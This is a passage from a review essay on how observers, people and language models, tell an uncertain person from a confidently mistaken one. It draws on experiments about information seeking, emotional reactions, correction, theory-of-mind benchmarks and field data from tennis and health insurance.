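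Such a diner could easily have taken the second path. If the long way round reduces the reward by 1 and noodles are worth 4 more than the cafe's food, any diner with p above 0.25 should go and check, because the cafe remains a fallback. Some of the written explanations are ambiguous too. One participant wrote that the diner "did not know there was a closer location", which could describe someone who had never thought about the nearer store and so had no belief about it that could be wrong.

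### Recognising someone who wants to find out

Seeing a demonstrator accept or refuse information helps observers recognise doubt. Aboody and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *From information-seeking actions (and their costs)*, point out that this evidence is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the information is to get. Ignorant people often skip information that is too hard to get, while knowledgeable people may confirm what they already know if checking is easy.

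In one experiment, 40 adults saw whether an explorer fetched a map before hunting for treasure on an island. They then judged both how much the explorer knew about the treasure's location and how much information the explorer thought the map contained. Their judgements correlated at 0.86 (95% interval 0.74 to 0.93) with the predictions of a model in which explorers weigh the information they expect to gain against the effort of fetching the map.

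Suppose the treasure is worth 10, and the explorer can dig only once and thinks their best guess has probability q of being right. A map they trust completely is then worth 10(1 − q) to them.

| Explorer | Value of the map | Map costs 0.2 | Map costs 2 | Map costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (q = 0.5), trusts the map | 5 | Fetches it | Fetches it | Skips it |
| Nearly sure (q = 0.95), trusts the map | 0.5 | Fetches it | Skips it | Skips it |
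| Certain, rightly or wrongly | 0 | Skips it | Skips it | Skips it |
| Unsure, thinks the map is blank | 0 | Skips it | Skips it | Skips it |

An observer who ignored how hard the map was to get would assume that anyone who fetched it didn't know where to dig and that anyone who skipped it did. But people may fetch a map that is easy to get even if they know where to dig, and may skip one that is hard to get even if they don't. People had to judge both questions at once because someone who turns down a map that is easy to get may know where to dig or may think the map is useless (last row).

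As with the traveller's phone call, refusing a cheap map can show that an explorer feels sure where the treasure is, but not that they are right. To check whether they are right, we have to know its location and see where they dig.

People can also recognise from movement alone that someone is trying to learn something. Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2023), in *Seeing and understanding epistemic actions*, filmed volunteers who shook a closed box to guess what was in it. In one round the volunteers tried to work out how many objects the box contained, and in the other what shape the objects were. Other people then watched two silent clips of the same volunteer and said which clip came from which round, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

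In the first experiment, 100 observers were right 76% of the time. But the box held coins in one round and a single solid object in the other, so observers might have been responding to the contents. Accuracy was 64% when the box held the same 20 small cubes in both rounds, without the players knowing, and also 64% when observers got only two sentences of explanation. People are therefore responding to the player's aim, but only weakly, since being right 64% of the time corresponds to odds of less than 2 to 1.

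Another version made the guessing harder, and only 4 of 18 players answered correctly in both rounds. Observers still identified the rounds correctly 66% of the time, and did better than chance even with players who got both answers wrong. This suggests that observers can see that someone is trying to find something out even when that person ends up with a false belief.

These observers already knew that the players wanted information. In the last experiment, Croom and colleagues asked observers why people were shaking the boxes, and 75% mentioned finding something out. This is closer to the judgement required for preference inference, although people have few other reasons to shake a closed box. A follow-up by the same group, *Learning or doing?* (2024), studies the harder distinction between acting to learn and acting to get something done. It gives the example of someone pressing on a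 door, either to open it or to check whether it's locked. If the door is locked, the same press could come from someone who mistakenly thought it would open or from someone who was only unsure.

### Faces and changes of mind

The demonstrator's behaviour after learning the truth may be more revealing. In *Rational inference of beliefs and desires from emotional expressions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018) tell a story about Grace, who hears that a plane has crashed on a route her coworker John often flies. Depending on the version, Grace wants John to live or to die, and believes he was on that plane or on a different, safe one. John then turns out to be alive or dead, which gives eight combinations.

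In the first experiment, 52 people saw only Grace's face when she learned what had happened to John. They could tell what she wanted, but they identified her belief correctly in only two of the eight cases, both of which involved true beliefs. They never identified a false belief, although the faces for false beliefs included surprise.

Another 57 people also saw Grace's face while she was still waiting to find out. This group gave the right combination of belief and desire the highest rating in all eight cases. They concluded that she had been wrong if her expression changed from happy to unhappy or the reverse, and right if it stayed the same.

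Surprise alone didn't help, which is odd because a false belief should produce surprise. A separate group who weren't told the story could identify the surprise in the same photographs. Wu, Baker and colleagues suggest that people who knew the story may have taken it as a stronger form of joy or distress. A death may also seem shocking even to someone who expected it. People usually did infer the false belief when they had also seen the earlier expression and the faces showed pure surprise instead of a mixture.

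Children with a mean age of 5.9 years showed a similar pattern in *Children's ability to infer beliefs and desires from emotional reactions*. They inferred beliefs from whether a person's expression changed between expecting an outcome and seeing it, but they didn't take a surprised face as a sign of a false belief.

In *Expecting the Unexpected*, infants aged 12 to 18 months looked longer at an improbable outcome than at a probable one, as infants usually do. After they saw someone react with surprise, this difference shrank or reversed. The proposed explanation is that the infants took the surprise as information about what was likely and revised their expectations. This inference works well if the surprised person had good reason for what they expected, but a confidently mistaken person's surprise would mislead the infants.

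In her story, Grace believes one thing or the other and is never unsure. Suppose instead that her feelings while she waits depend on how likely she thinks good news is, with 1 for certain good news, 0 for even odds and −1 for certain bad news. If she is sure of good news and the news is bad, her feelings drop by 2, from happy to unhappy. If she thinks the odds are even, they drop by only 1, from neutral to unhappy. An observer who saw her face before and after the news could therefore tell doubt from false certainty if they knew how openly she shows her feelings, but nobody in these experiments had to do so.

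A change of mind is evidence of the same kind. In *Beliefs about desires*, by Jara-Ettinger, Lydic and colleagues, four- and five-year-olds heard about two puppets who both chose the same unfamiliar fruit, such as a rambutan. One puppet knew what the fruits tasted like and the other didn't. The second puppet was uncertain about its own reward, since nobody can be sure they like a fruit they have never tasted.

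| What the children heard | What they had to work out | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which puppet knew the fruits | Which one said "Yum!" and which said "Yuck!" | 16 of 16 |
| Which puppet knew the fruits | Which one changed its mind | 15 of 16 |
| Which puppet said "Yum!" and which said "Yuck!" | Which one hadn't known the taste | 24 of 32, over two runs |
| Which puppet changed its mind | Which one hadn't known the taste | 13 of 16 |

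Children did slightly worse when they had to reason back from behavior to knowledge, but 24 out of 32 still answered correctly, a result that guessing would produce only about once in 300 tries. So even young children understand that someone's first choice may reflect only a guess about what they will like.

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues say that a friend who swaps one chocolate for another may have been "naïve, unsure, or wrong". A switch alone is consistent with all three, and the children were never asked which they thought it was. The researchers also note that children may expect a newcomer to enjoy exploring. One way to test this would be to have a puppet taste one fruit, say "Yum!" and then try the other anyway. Since that puppet wasn't disappointed, it would seem more likely to be curious about the other fruit than to be correcting a mistake.

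### When people and the model make the same mistake

A correlation of 0.9 between people's judgements and a model's is strong evidence that the model describes how people judge, but not that the judgements are right. Suppose people assume that anyone who doesn't phone ahead is sure the bridge is open, and the model is built on the same assumption. Their judgements will agree about a traveller who is full of doubt but hates making phone calls, and both will be wrong.

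Another experiment by Wu, Baker and colleagues had a similar result. In it, Grace finds an unlabeled container of white powder in a chemical factory and puts some in John's coffee. In half of the eight cases, her action doesn't fit the belief and desire that the researchers used to choose her expression. For example, she wants John to live but thinks the powder is poison. The 49 people who saw her face after the outcome recognised what she wanted, but in all four of these cases they chose the wrong belief, the one that would have made her action sensible.

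The model produced the same choices, and its correlation with people's answers was 0.985, the highest in any of the main experiments. Another 53 people also saw Grace's face before the outcome, but even they rated the right combination above the others in only one of the four cases.

People's answer was arguably the better guess, since hardly anyone puts what they think is poison in the coffee of someone they want to live. But it shows that when people can't see what someone believes, they assume a belief that makes the action rational. An observer program that assumes good planning does the same, so human judges are unlikely to catch its errors when that assumption is wrong.

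The high correlation is also less surprising because the model's inputs were human judgements. Separate groups of participants had rated how plausible each belief and desire was, how likely Grace would be to act as she did, and how well each expression fitted. The model combined these ratings by Bayes' rule. Its success shows that people's conclusions follow from their assumptions, but not whether those assumptions are true.

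Evans and colleagues chose human judgement as their standard because they thought people were good at inferring preferences in simple, familiar settings. In their final experiment, 50 people saw a diner choose the donut store twice and the vegetarian cafe once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner really preferred the cafe, and 54% of people thought the diner did. The 95% margin of error on that 54% is about 14 points either way (the paper gives 7), so the result is also consistent with random guessing. Evans and colleagues say finding an alternative to human judgement is a priority for later work.

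Testing whether observers are right, rather than whether they agree with a model, requires a demonstrator whose aim or belief is known. The student at the food trucks is a cartoon with no real beliefs to check against. The box-shaking players were real people with an assigned question, so we can say that observers were right 64% of the time. Droop and Bramley (2022), in *Inferring epistemic intention in simulated physical microworlds*, used a similar design. They showed 110 adults recordings of real players who were trying to learn either the force between two simulated objects or which was heavier. They also calculated how much each player's actions could reveal about that property, which makes it possible to tell a poor observer from a demonstrator whose actions contained little information.

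In an equivalent experiment on beliefs, researchers would give some demonstrators accurate odds and others a convincing falsehood, record what they do, and ask observers which demonstrators were misled. None of the experiments described here did this.

### Language models: "doesn't know" and "wrongly believes"

Tests of language models usually have a known answer, because the researchers write the story and decide what each character has seen. Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, scored ignorance and false belief separately. They tested six models on simulated households where people look for objects, move them and send each other messages. Each model was given the full history and had to identify where each person thought each object was.

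The table gives the share of questions the models got right in each of three kinds of case. In the first, the person's belief is up to date. In the second, the right answer is "unknown", for example because the person searched for the object and didn't find it. In the third, the belief is outdated because the object has moved since the person last had news of it.

| Model | Up to date | Unknown | Outdated |
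|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 54% | 52% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59% | 73% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80% | 46% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 48% | 64% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92% | 99% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 99.9% | 100% | 94% |

The best models distinguish ignorance from false belief well. Recognising the two also seems to take partly different skills. The two smallest Qwen models did far better on unknown locations than on outdated ones, while Claude did better on outdated ones. When Claude got an "unknown" wrong, it generally credited someone with a belief they had no evidence for. An observer who does this when inferring preferences would interpret an uncertain person's search as if that person knew where everything was.

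Much of the difficulty is keeping track of who saw what. When Yin and colleagues told the models which evidence about locations each person had received, Claude's scores rose to 85% for unknown locations and 83% for outdated ones, and the largest Qwen model's rose to 86% and 81%. The two smaller models still got fewer than a quarter of the outdated locations right. These figures come from 43 household set-ups with one run each, so small differences between models are unreliable.

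A high overall score can hide a complete failure to represent false beliefs. The second task involved five people's calendars, some of which changed without everyone hearing about it. In the versions where news of the changes spread privately, a program that assumed everyone knew the true calendars would get 98.5% of the individual entries right, but it would miss every entry where someone's belief was outdated.

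A model can also choose the right plan without considering anyone's beliefs. The models had to schedule five meetings as each person would, given what that person knew. In 96% of cases, the best plan for someone who knew everything was also a best plan for the person with outdated information. The person's own information led to a different plan in only 19 cases. Gemini got all 19 right, the largest Qwen model 13, Claude and GPT 10 each, and the two smallest models none. On the 91 stories used to compare identifying beliefs with planning, Claude identified every person's calendar beliefs correctly but produced the best plan for only 68% of those people. Knowing what someone believes evidently doesn't guarantee working out what they would do, and inferring preferences from actions requires both.

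A perfect score on the household test would still leave two gaps. The test has a single "unknown" answer, so it doesn't cover someone who assigns a probability of 0.7 to the kitchen and 0.3 to the bedroom and plans accordingly. The models also infer beliefs from what people saw, and assume that people keep a belief until they get new evidence. But real people may become less sure as their information ages, and an observer of behavior often doesn't know what the demonstrator saw.

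*ZenGen* (2026) reports a much broader test of social reasoning, with 3,481 questions and 20 models. The best model answered 72% of the questions correctly. But that score combines 17 abilities, including reasoning about relationships and social norms, so it doesn't show how well a model distinguishes doubt from error.

An older benchmark, *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024), does start from behavior. It has 600 questions about videos and descriptions of a person searching a simulated home. In one type of question, Jennifer is about to open a cabinet with no cupcake in it. If she has been trying to get a cupcake, does she think there is one inside, or that there isn't? The benchmark counts "there is" as correct and labels this a false belief.

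But Jennifer may just be checking. Suppose she knows that a cupcake is equally likely to be in any of eight cabinets. She gives the first one a probability of only 1/8, but opening it is still a sensible way to start. Neither answer describes her well, and the one marked correct describes her as confidently mistaken when she is only unsure. Jin and colleagues found that people were good at answering the benchmark's questions, but these participants had to choose between the same two answers. Adding a third option, that she doesn't know where the cupcake is and is looking for it, would show whether people and language models can recognise a search.

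## Confidence experiments: information search and reactions to correction

People's beliefs are easier to study when they report their confidence. In many psychology experiments, people answer a question, rate their confidence, and then either can seek more information or hear that they were wrong. If the planning models describe people well, those who feel sure should seek less information, whether or not they are right, and change their beliefs less in response to weak evidence.

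### Confidence when accuracy is equal

People who feel sure of an answer tend to be right, so they may ask for less information simply because they need less. To test whether confidence itself affects how much information people ask for, an experimenter needs two conditions in which people are equally accurate but differ in confidence.

Desender, Boldt and Yeung (2018), in *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making*, varied people's confidence while keeping their accuracy about the same. They did this by making the evidence either weak or variable, and people were less confident when it was variable. The 20 participants also asked for further information more often when the evidence was variable, and a preregistered replication with 50 people found the same.

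In a follow-up study, *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making* (Desender, Murphy and colleagues, 2019), people briefly saw eight colored shapes and judged whether their average color was closer to red or to blue. A correct answer earned 5 points, an error lost 5, and choosing a second, easier look took away 1 point. A second look was worthwhile if it raised the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. As in the earlier study, the 15 people in the analysis took the second look more often when the colors varied, but this time their confidence ratings didn't differ between the two matched conditions. Across all conditions, people took a second look about 8 percentage points less often for each standard deviation increase in confidence, after controlling for accuracy, response time and the type of difficulty.

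Recordings of brain activity strengthen the link. The researchers trained a program to tell high confidence from low in these recordings, using trials where nobody could ask for a second look. On other trials, the program predicted better than chance when people would ask for one.

Participants looked again on anywhere from 2% to 94% of trials. Average confidence didn't explain this variation, although with 15 people the correlation could be between −0.33 and 0.66. Someone who asks for more information than they usually do is probably less sure than usual. But someone who rarely asks may not ask even when they are unsure.

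### Sure and wrong about the news

Guigon, Villeval and Dreher (2024), in *Metacognition biases information seeking in assessing ambiguous news*, studied a case where confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy. They chose news items so ambiguous that their 258 participants judged only 51.6% correctly, and confidence explained about 0.1% of the variation in accuracy. Participants said how likely each item was to be true, under a payment scheme that made answering honestly the best strategy. They then chose whether to receive a fact-checking article about it.

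They still asked for the article more often when they were less confident. The odds of asking were 6.4 times as high at the lowest confidence as at the highest for items they had judged false, and 2.6 times as high for items they had judged true. They were about as likely to be wrong when they felt sure as when they didn't, so when they felt sure they were passing up information they needed just as much. We would expect a confidently mistaken demonstrator to do the same.

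The article came by email after the experiment and couldn't affect anyone's earnings, so the requests reflect curiosity more than practical value. People could also bid money to have their choice carried out. Those who didn't want the article offered about 12 cents on average to avoid it, and they offered more when they were more confident. A planner who can ignore information for free would never pay to avoid it. Some participants may just not have wanted another email, but an observer who assumes that information never has negative value will misread people like this.

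Confidence is usually a better guide to the truth than this. In *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate* (2026), people were more likely to be right about a headline when they were more confident in that judgement. But people with high confidence in general, measured on an unrelated perceptual task, were worse at telling false headlines from true ones.

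In *Confidence-driven information seeking is suboptimal in the context of fake news* (2025), 314 Americans also searched for information mainly when they were unsure. The extra information made them more accurate about true headlines, but they still did no better than chance on fake ones. An observer therefore shouldn't assume that someone who has searched now knows the truth.

Few experiments have made people overconfident and measured whether they then search for less information. *Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing* notes that direct evidence is scarce. An experiment in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* comes close. People diagnosed diseases after receiving no background knowledge, a little, or more. Those with a little knowledge asked for further information 15 percentage points less often than those with none, and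 22 points less often than those with more. The small amount of knowledge may have made them overconfident, but it could also have changed other things.

### Unsure people who don't look

Even if confidence reduces search, we can't always infer confidence from a lack of search. *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty* (Schulz, Rollwage and colleagues, 2020) found that this inference would be wrong for more dogmatic people.

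The participants, 370 American adults in one study and 364 in another, judged which of two flickering boxes held more dots. They rated their confidence and could then give up 5 or 20 points for a clearer view before their final answer, which earned 100 points if correct. Confidence strongly predicted whether they chose to look again, with each unit on the model's confidence scale cutting the odds by a factor of about seven. The participants also filled in questionnaires measuring dogmatism, or how rigidly they held their views in general.

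More dogmatic people were as accurate on the first judgement as everyone else, and no more confident, but they paid for the clearer view slightly less often. The standardized effect was −0.12, and dogmatism accounted for only about 1% of the variation in search. If we took two participants at random, the more dogmatic one would search less about 54% of the time. The effect is therefore much too small to use for judging an individual.

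It matters more as a counterexample. Dogmatic participants' choices followed their own confidence less closely, mainly when they were unsure. They weren't more sensitive to the price, and refusing information didn't save them time, because people who refused had to watch empty boxes for just as long. Refusing wasn't a good way to save money either, since they ended up less accurate and earned less. An observer who saw only the refusals would wrongly conclude that these people were surer than the others, when they were just as unsure but sought less information.

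### Asking a question or covering every case

The dot task offers only one way to deal with doubt, but in conversation people can ask what someone wants or give an answer that covers every possibility. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) studies how people choose between the two.

In the first experiment, 125 people imagined situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks what drinks there are. In some cases the customer was equally likely to want a cocktail or a soft drink, and in others the customer was almost certain to want a particular one of the two. The bar had either four drinks or eight. Participants could list every drink, list only one kind, or ask which kind the customer wanted. Listing every drink is a hedge that serves either kind of customer but gives each a longer answer than is ideal.

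With eight drinks, uncertainty about the customer raised the odds of asking a question about fivefold. With four drinks, it had no clear effect on questions, but people listed everything more often. Unsure people therefore hedge this way when it is easy and otherwise ask, so an observer who counts only questions will miss much of their doubt.

Tsvilodub and colleagues explain this with *expected regret*, which is how much worse the best available answer is, on average, than the answer you would give if you knew what the customer wanted. This is the value of perfect information, calculated like the value of the traveller's phone call. In their model, the chance of asking rises smoothly with expected regret. The table uses the average fitted values, on a scale where giving exactly the right kind of list is worth 1.

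| Situation | Best answer without asking | Expected regret | Chance of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight drinks, customer could want either kind | List everything | 0.32 | 62% |
| Eight drinks, customer probably wants one kind | List that kind | 0.17 | 49% |
| Four drinks, customer could want either kind | List everything | 0.11 | 44% |
| Four drinks, customer probably wants one kind | List everything | 0.11 | 44% |

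If we extend the fitted curve to a bartender with no doubt, it still gives a 34% chance of asking. So a single question would be weak evidence of doubt, favoring the most uncertain bartender over a certain one by less than two to one.

The second experiment, with 120 people, used instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Participants rated how likely they were to ask which cabinet, on a scale from 0 to 100. The rating was 20 points higher with some uncertainty than with none, but more uncertainty didn't raise it further. Their willingness to open a cabinet without asking fell by 26 points with some uncertainty and by another 8 with more. More serious consequences for a mistake, such as breaking down the wrong door, added only about 4 points to the rating for asking. An observer can therefore learn from a question that someone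 is unsure, but not how unsure they are.

Both experiments varied how uncertain the situation was without measuring confidence, and people only said what they would do. Nobody had a false belief. A new version could easily add one by telling some of the bartenders, wrongly, that the customers nearly always want soft drinks. Those bartenders would probably stop asking and start giving the wrong list.

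### Why confident errors can be easy to correct

In a 2001 experiment by Butterfield and Metcalfe, described in Brod's *Predicting as a learning strategy* (2021), people answered trivia questions, rated their confidence and then saw the correct answers. On a second test five minutes later, they were more likely to remember the correct answer if they had been confident in the wrong one. Psychologists call this the *hypercorrection effect*. It is the opposite of what we might expect from a Bayesian, who needs more evidence to change their mind when they are sure of something. Later experiments also found the effect in children and, more weakly, in older adults.

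Metcalfe and Eich (2019) measured the effect again in *Memory and truth*, with 29 students and 64 questions. Among the questions a student got wrong, the average correlation (gamma) between confidence and later recall of the correction was 0.29. This means that if a student remembered one correction and forgot another, the remembered one was for the more confident error about 65% of the time.

The usual explanation is surprise. Brod cites a study by Butterfield and Mangels that recorded brain activity while people read the correct answer. Electrical signs of surprise and arousal were associated with better memory for the answer later, especially after confident errors. Fazio and Marsh found that people who had been confidently wrong also remembered the font color of the correction better, as they would if the correction had caught their attention. Brod points out that these studies had no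 comparison group that saw the answers without first committing to a guess. So we can't tell whether the guess itself matters or only the belief behind it.

Part of the conflict with Bayes' rule arises because the rule describes how much a person should believe a correction, while the hypercorrection effect is about how well people remember one. The Bayesian prediction also depends on how reliable the correction is. The table shows how strongly a person who has answered a yes-or-no question wrongly believes their answer before and after hearing that it is wrong.

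| Belief before | Source is right 75% of the time | Source is right 99% of the time | Source is always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0 |

With the weakest source, the most confident person moves least, by 0.02. With the perfect source, they move most, by 0.99. In general, if the message is L times as likely when the answer is wrong as when it's right, the belief that moves furthest is

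p = √L / (1 + √L)

The prior belief that changes most is 0.63 when the source is right 75% of the time (L = 3) and 0.91 when it is right 99% of the time (L = 99). So we should expect a confident Bayesian to change their mind a lot after an authoritative correction, unless they were completely certain.

### When the correction may be false

Metcalfe and Eich's experiment also tested how people respond when they don't know whether to trust the feedback. When students had answered correctly, they saw a plausible false answer, and nobody told them which feedback was true. Afterward, they had to give the word they had seen as feedback on one test and the true answer on another.

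The correlation of 0.29 comes from the first test. On the second, confidence in the original error had almost no relation to whether students gave the correct answer (gamma = 0.08, 95% interval about −0.02 to 0.18). Students remembered corrections to their confident errors better but weren't clearly more likely to believe them. Greater reluctance to accept these corrections may have offset the better memory for them.

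Overall, students recalled 58% of the corrections to their errors but gave the correct answer only 48% of the time. In a second experiment, Metcalfe and Eich told a new group whether each piece of feedback was true. This group recalled 67% of the corrections and gave the correct answer 66% of the time, so the gap almost disappeared. Metcalfe and Eich also cite Rich and colleagues, who found that people's belief in feedback affects whether they correct their errors. Much of the conflict between hypercorrection and Bayes' rule therefore seems to disappear once we account for authority.

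Among students who had been right, however, the more confident ones were more likely to return to their original answer after seeing a false one (gamma = 0.52). Metcalfe and Eich conclude that people know more about whether they are right than can be seen from their ratings, probably because they can judge whether the feedback is plausible. The same confidence rating can therefore go with a firmer belief in someone who is right than in someone who is wrong. Across the five experiments, people remembered corrections to confident errors especially well whether the corrections were true or false, so those who had been confidently wrong were no better protected against another falsehood.

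When people know that feedback is unreliable, confidence does make them pay less attention to it. Ben Yehuda, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Regulates Feedback Processing During Human Probabilistic Learning*, had people learn which mouse button went with which picture. A smiling or displeased face indicated whether they had chosen correctly, but they knew it was wrong a quarter of the time. Their confidence kept rising after their accuracy levelled off, which let the researchers study confidence while accuracy stayed roughly constant.

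More confident learners changed their beliefs less after seeing a displeased face, and their brains responded less to feedback. In a third experiment, more confident learners were also less willing to pay for feedback, and their choices depended on how confident they felt rather than how accurate they were.

The weaker brain response looks like the reverse of the hypercorrection results, but the feedback in this experiment was often wrong. Someone who is 95% sure of an answer should therefore give a displeased face a probability of 0.275, so seeing one carries 1.9 bits of surprise. If feedback were always right, the probability would be 0.05 and the surprise 4.3 bits. With unreliable faces, surprise can't exceed 2 bits however sure the learner is. It should still rise slightly with confidence, so surprise alone can't explain why the response got weaker. Ben Yehuda and colleagues' explanation,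 based on a Bayesian model, is that confident learners expect to learn less from the feedback.

### Blaming the key

A person may also cling to a false rule because they doubt the evidence against it. In *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026) analyzed how 100 children aged 7 to 10 tried to open five boxes with 13 keys in five minutes. A teacher had told them, as a definite fact, that each key opens the box of the same color. This was true only of the red box. For the others, the number on the key had to match the number of shapes on the box, which children could count only by picking up the box. Even the right key sometimes failed.

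A child who was certain of the color rule would have no reason to examine a box. Yet 22 children began by examining one, and 21 first tried a key that didn't fit the rule, so quite a few seem to have had doubts from the start. Thirty children never examined a box, even though the color rule soon failed, but they may have been unsure too. A child who hasn't thought that the number of shapes might matter has no reason to count them, so examining a box wouldn't help, however confused the child is. In the end, 66 children opened every box, but only 15% then applied the true rule to new boxes.

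In Qin and colleagues' model, each child has their own estimate of how reliable the keys are. Suppose a child gives the color rule a probability of 0.9 and thinks that the right key works only half the time. A failure then halves the odds on the rule, so the probability falls to 0.82, and it takes four failures before the child thinks the rule is more likely wrong than right. If the child trusted the keys completely, one failure would be enough.

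The model that best fitted the number of boxes children opened over time included both doubts about the keys and the ability to invent new rules. Its average misfit was 46, compared with 100 without the doubts and 109 without the new rules. But including doubts about the keys did not significantly improve Qin and colleagues' predictions of which key each child would try next. Children did often retry a key that had just failed, which suggests that some blamed the lock. Nobody asked the children how sure they were, so we can't separate those who trusted the teacher from those who distrusted the keys.

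### Saying you are certain

These findings matter less if people don't mean what they say about their confidence. In *Measuring Misperceptions?*, Graham (2023) examined survey respondents who said they were 100% certain of a falsehood about topics such as climate change, vaccine side effects or COVID-19 deaths. Many gave a different answer when surveyed again later. Their answers were about as unstable as those of people who claimed to be certain of uncontroversial falsehoods, such as that electrons are larger than atoms.

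Graham concludes that most such answers are "miseducated" guesses, which people work out on the spot by mistaken reasoning, rather than firmly held false beliefs. Careless answering may also explain some of the instability. In either case, a respondent who ticks "100% certain" usually isn't at p = 1 in the planning models' sense, because their answer changes too easily. This also helps explain why confident errors in trivia are so easy to correct.

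Suppose a traveller says they are certain that the bridge is open, but acts as if the probability were 0.8. An observer who believed them would again attribute the effect of their doubt to their preferences, and so underestimate how much they value the bridge.

### What an observer could use without ratings

Extra search is the best-supported behavioral sign that someone is uncertain rather than confidently mistaken. People look for more information when they feel less sure, even when accuracy is equal, and they also hedge when that is easier than asking. A lack of search is much less informative, because some unsure people don't look. Resistance to correction can reveal confidence when the evidence is weak, provided the observer knows how reliable the person thinks the evidence is. But a confidently mistaken person may change their mind completely when a trusted source corrects them, so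 a quick change of mind doesn't show that they were unsure.

None of these experiments tried to infer what people wanted, and most either fixed the rewards in advance or left them out. In the dot task, a correct answer earned 100 points and the clearer view cost as little as 5. Suppose the clearer view would raise a person's chance of being right from 0.70 to 0.85, and they turn it down. An observer who assumes the person knows these probabilities will infer that a correct answer is worth less than 33 points to them, and that they hardly care about winning. But the person may have been overconfident and thought the view would raise their chance only from 0.98 to 0.99. Their confidence rating would help the observer distinguish overconfidence from indifference. It wouldn't help with a dogmatic participant, who wants the points and admits to being unsure but still turns down the clearer view.

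## Field data: real choices with beliefs measured separately

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely set the reward or control what people believe, but economists have found settings where they know one of the two or can ask about it. Professional tennis players want to win, so economists can learn about their beliefs from their choices. When employees choose a health insurance plan, economists can survey them to find out what they know about it.

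Economists often use inferred preferences to predict how people will respond to an untried policy. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been very high and have varied little. A team of economists estimated what Danes want from a car, then simulated their choices under lower taxes. If buyers had been wrong about, say, fuel costs, a model based on the assumption that they were right would have counted their mistake as a preference.

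### Where to serve

A tennis server can aim at the receiver's left, right or body, and gets a second serve if the first one misses. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) studied these choices using volunteers' records of professional matches. Their main analysis covers ten pairings of server and receiver among six former world number ones, with 1,050 to 2,372 serves per pairing. They assume the server wants only to win the service game, the run of points in which one player serves.

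If a server has found the best mix of directions, each direction should offer the same chance of winning the game. Otherwise the server would gain by using the better one more often. Anderson and colleagues checked this in three steps:

1. Use the results of past serves to estimate how likely each kind of serve is to land in, and how likely the server is then to win the point.
2. Calculate which serves would win the most games, given those probabilities.
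3. Look for beliefs about the probabilities that would make the player's actual serves sensible, with softmax choice.

Knowing the reward isn't enough to determine beliefs, so the believed probabilities must also fit the results of the serves as well as possible, which keeps them close to the true probabilities.

The table shows four of the pairings. The last column gives the share of games the server would expect to win if they held the inferred beliefs and planned the whole game.

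| Server and receiver | Games won | With the best serves | Expected by the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71% | 92% | 65% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 83% | 94% | 80% |
| Federer to Djokovic | 81% | 88% | 76% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 87% | 58% |

Whether these players look like pessimists depends on how far ahead we assume they plan. If we assume Murray is only trying to win the current point, the beliefs that explain his serves imply that he wins 72% of his games, which matches his actual rate. This assumption fitted best for four of the ten pairings. Assuming that the server thinks only about the current serve fitted best for three, and assuming that the server plans the whole game fitted best for one. None of the three assumptions explained the other two pairings well.

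Anderson and colleagues conclude that the players lose games mainly because they misjudge their own and their opponents' strengths, not because they plan badly. The inferred beliefs make the three directions look more alike than they were.

### Unsure servers, or mistaken ones?

The model gives each server fixed beliefs that no result can change, so it treats every server it fits as confidently mistaken. But a server who has no idea which direction is best would also expect about the same result from each. By the averaging argument, a single serve can't distinguish the two, and nobody measured how confident the players were.

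They could reasonably be unsure, even after years of play. In the recorded matches, Nadal hit about 430 first serves to Federer's right. If he won 65% of those points, the 95% margin of error on that figure would be about 4.5 percentage points either way. Differences of that size matter because small advantages add up over a game. Raising a server's chance of winning each point from 50% to 55% raises their chance of winning a service game from 50% to 62%.

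There is also some evidence that the players were still learning. When Anderson and colleagues compared different periods, they found no clear change in how well each kind of serve worked, but in nine of the ten pairings the server had changed how often they used each direction. They suggest that this may reflect learning, experimentation, or a move from one equilibrium to another. We could test for learning by checking whether servers moved toward the directions that had worked best, which a confidently mistaken server would have no reason to do.

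The players may also have been less wrong than the table suggests, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose all three directions really win 65% of points, and we estimate each from 100 serves. The highest estimate will average about 69%. Switching to that direction would then appear to raise the server's chance of winning a game from 83% to 89%, when it would actually make no difference.

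Anderson and colleagues tested their recommended serves against 500 random variations of the estimated probabilities, and the serves still did well. But they centered the variations on the same estimates they had used to choose the serves, so this doesn't remove the problem. It would be better to choose the serves using half of the matches and test them on the other half. Anderson and colleagues also calculated the gains assuming that the receiver doesn't adapt, so they don't advise players to copy the strategy.

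Their direct tests of whether all directions are equally good don't have this selection problem, and a conservative version rejected equality for six of the ten pairings. But Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, examined nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates were very close to what equilibrium theory predicts. Anderson and colleagues attribute much of the difference to having accounted for the direction of previous serves. Without that adjustment, they could reject equal chances of winning the point for only two pairings. Yet the previous direction had a statistically clear effect on the results of serves in only two of the ten pairings. I therefore put more weight on the finding that some players misjudge some serves than on the size of the gains.

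### Choosing a health plan

In insurance, the unknown preference is usually risk aversion. *Health Insurance for "Humans"* (Handel and Kolstad, 2013) studied a firm with about 55,000 US employees, who chose between two main plans. One covered nearly all medical bills, and the other had a high deductible, the amount people pay themselves before the insurance starts to pay. Both gave access to the same doctors and treatments.

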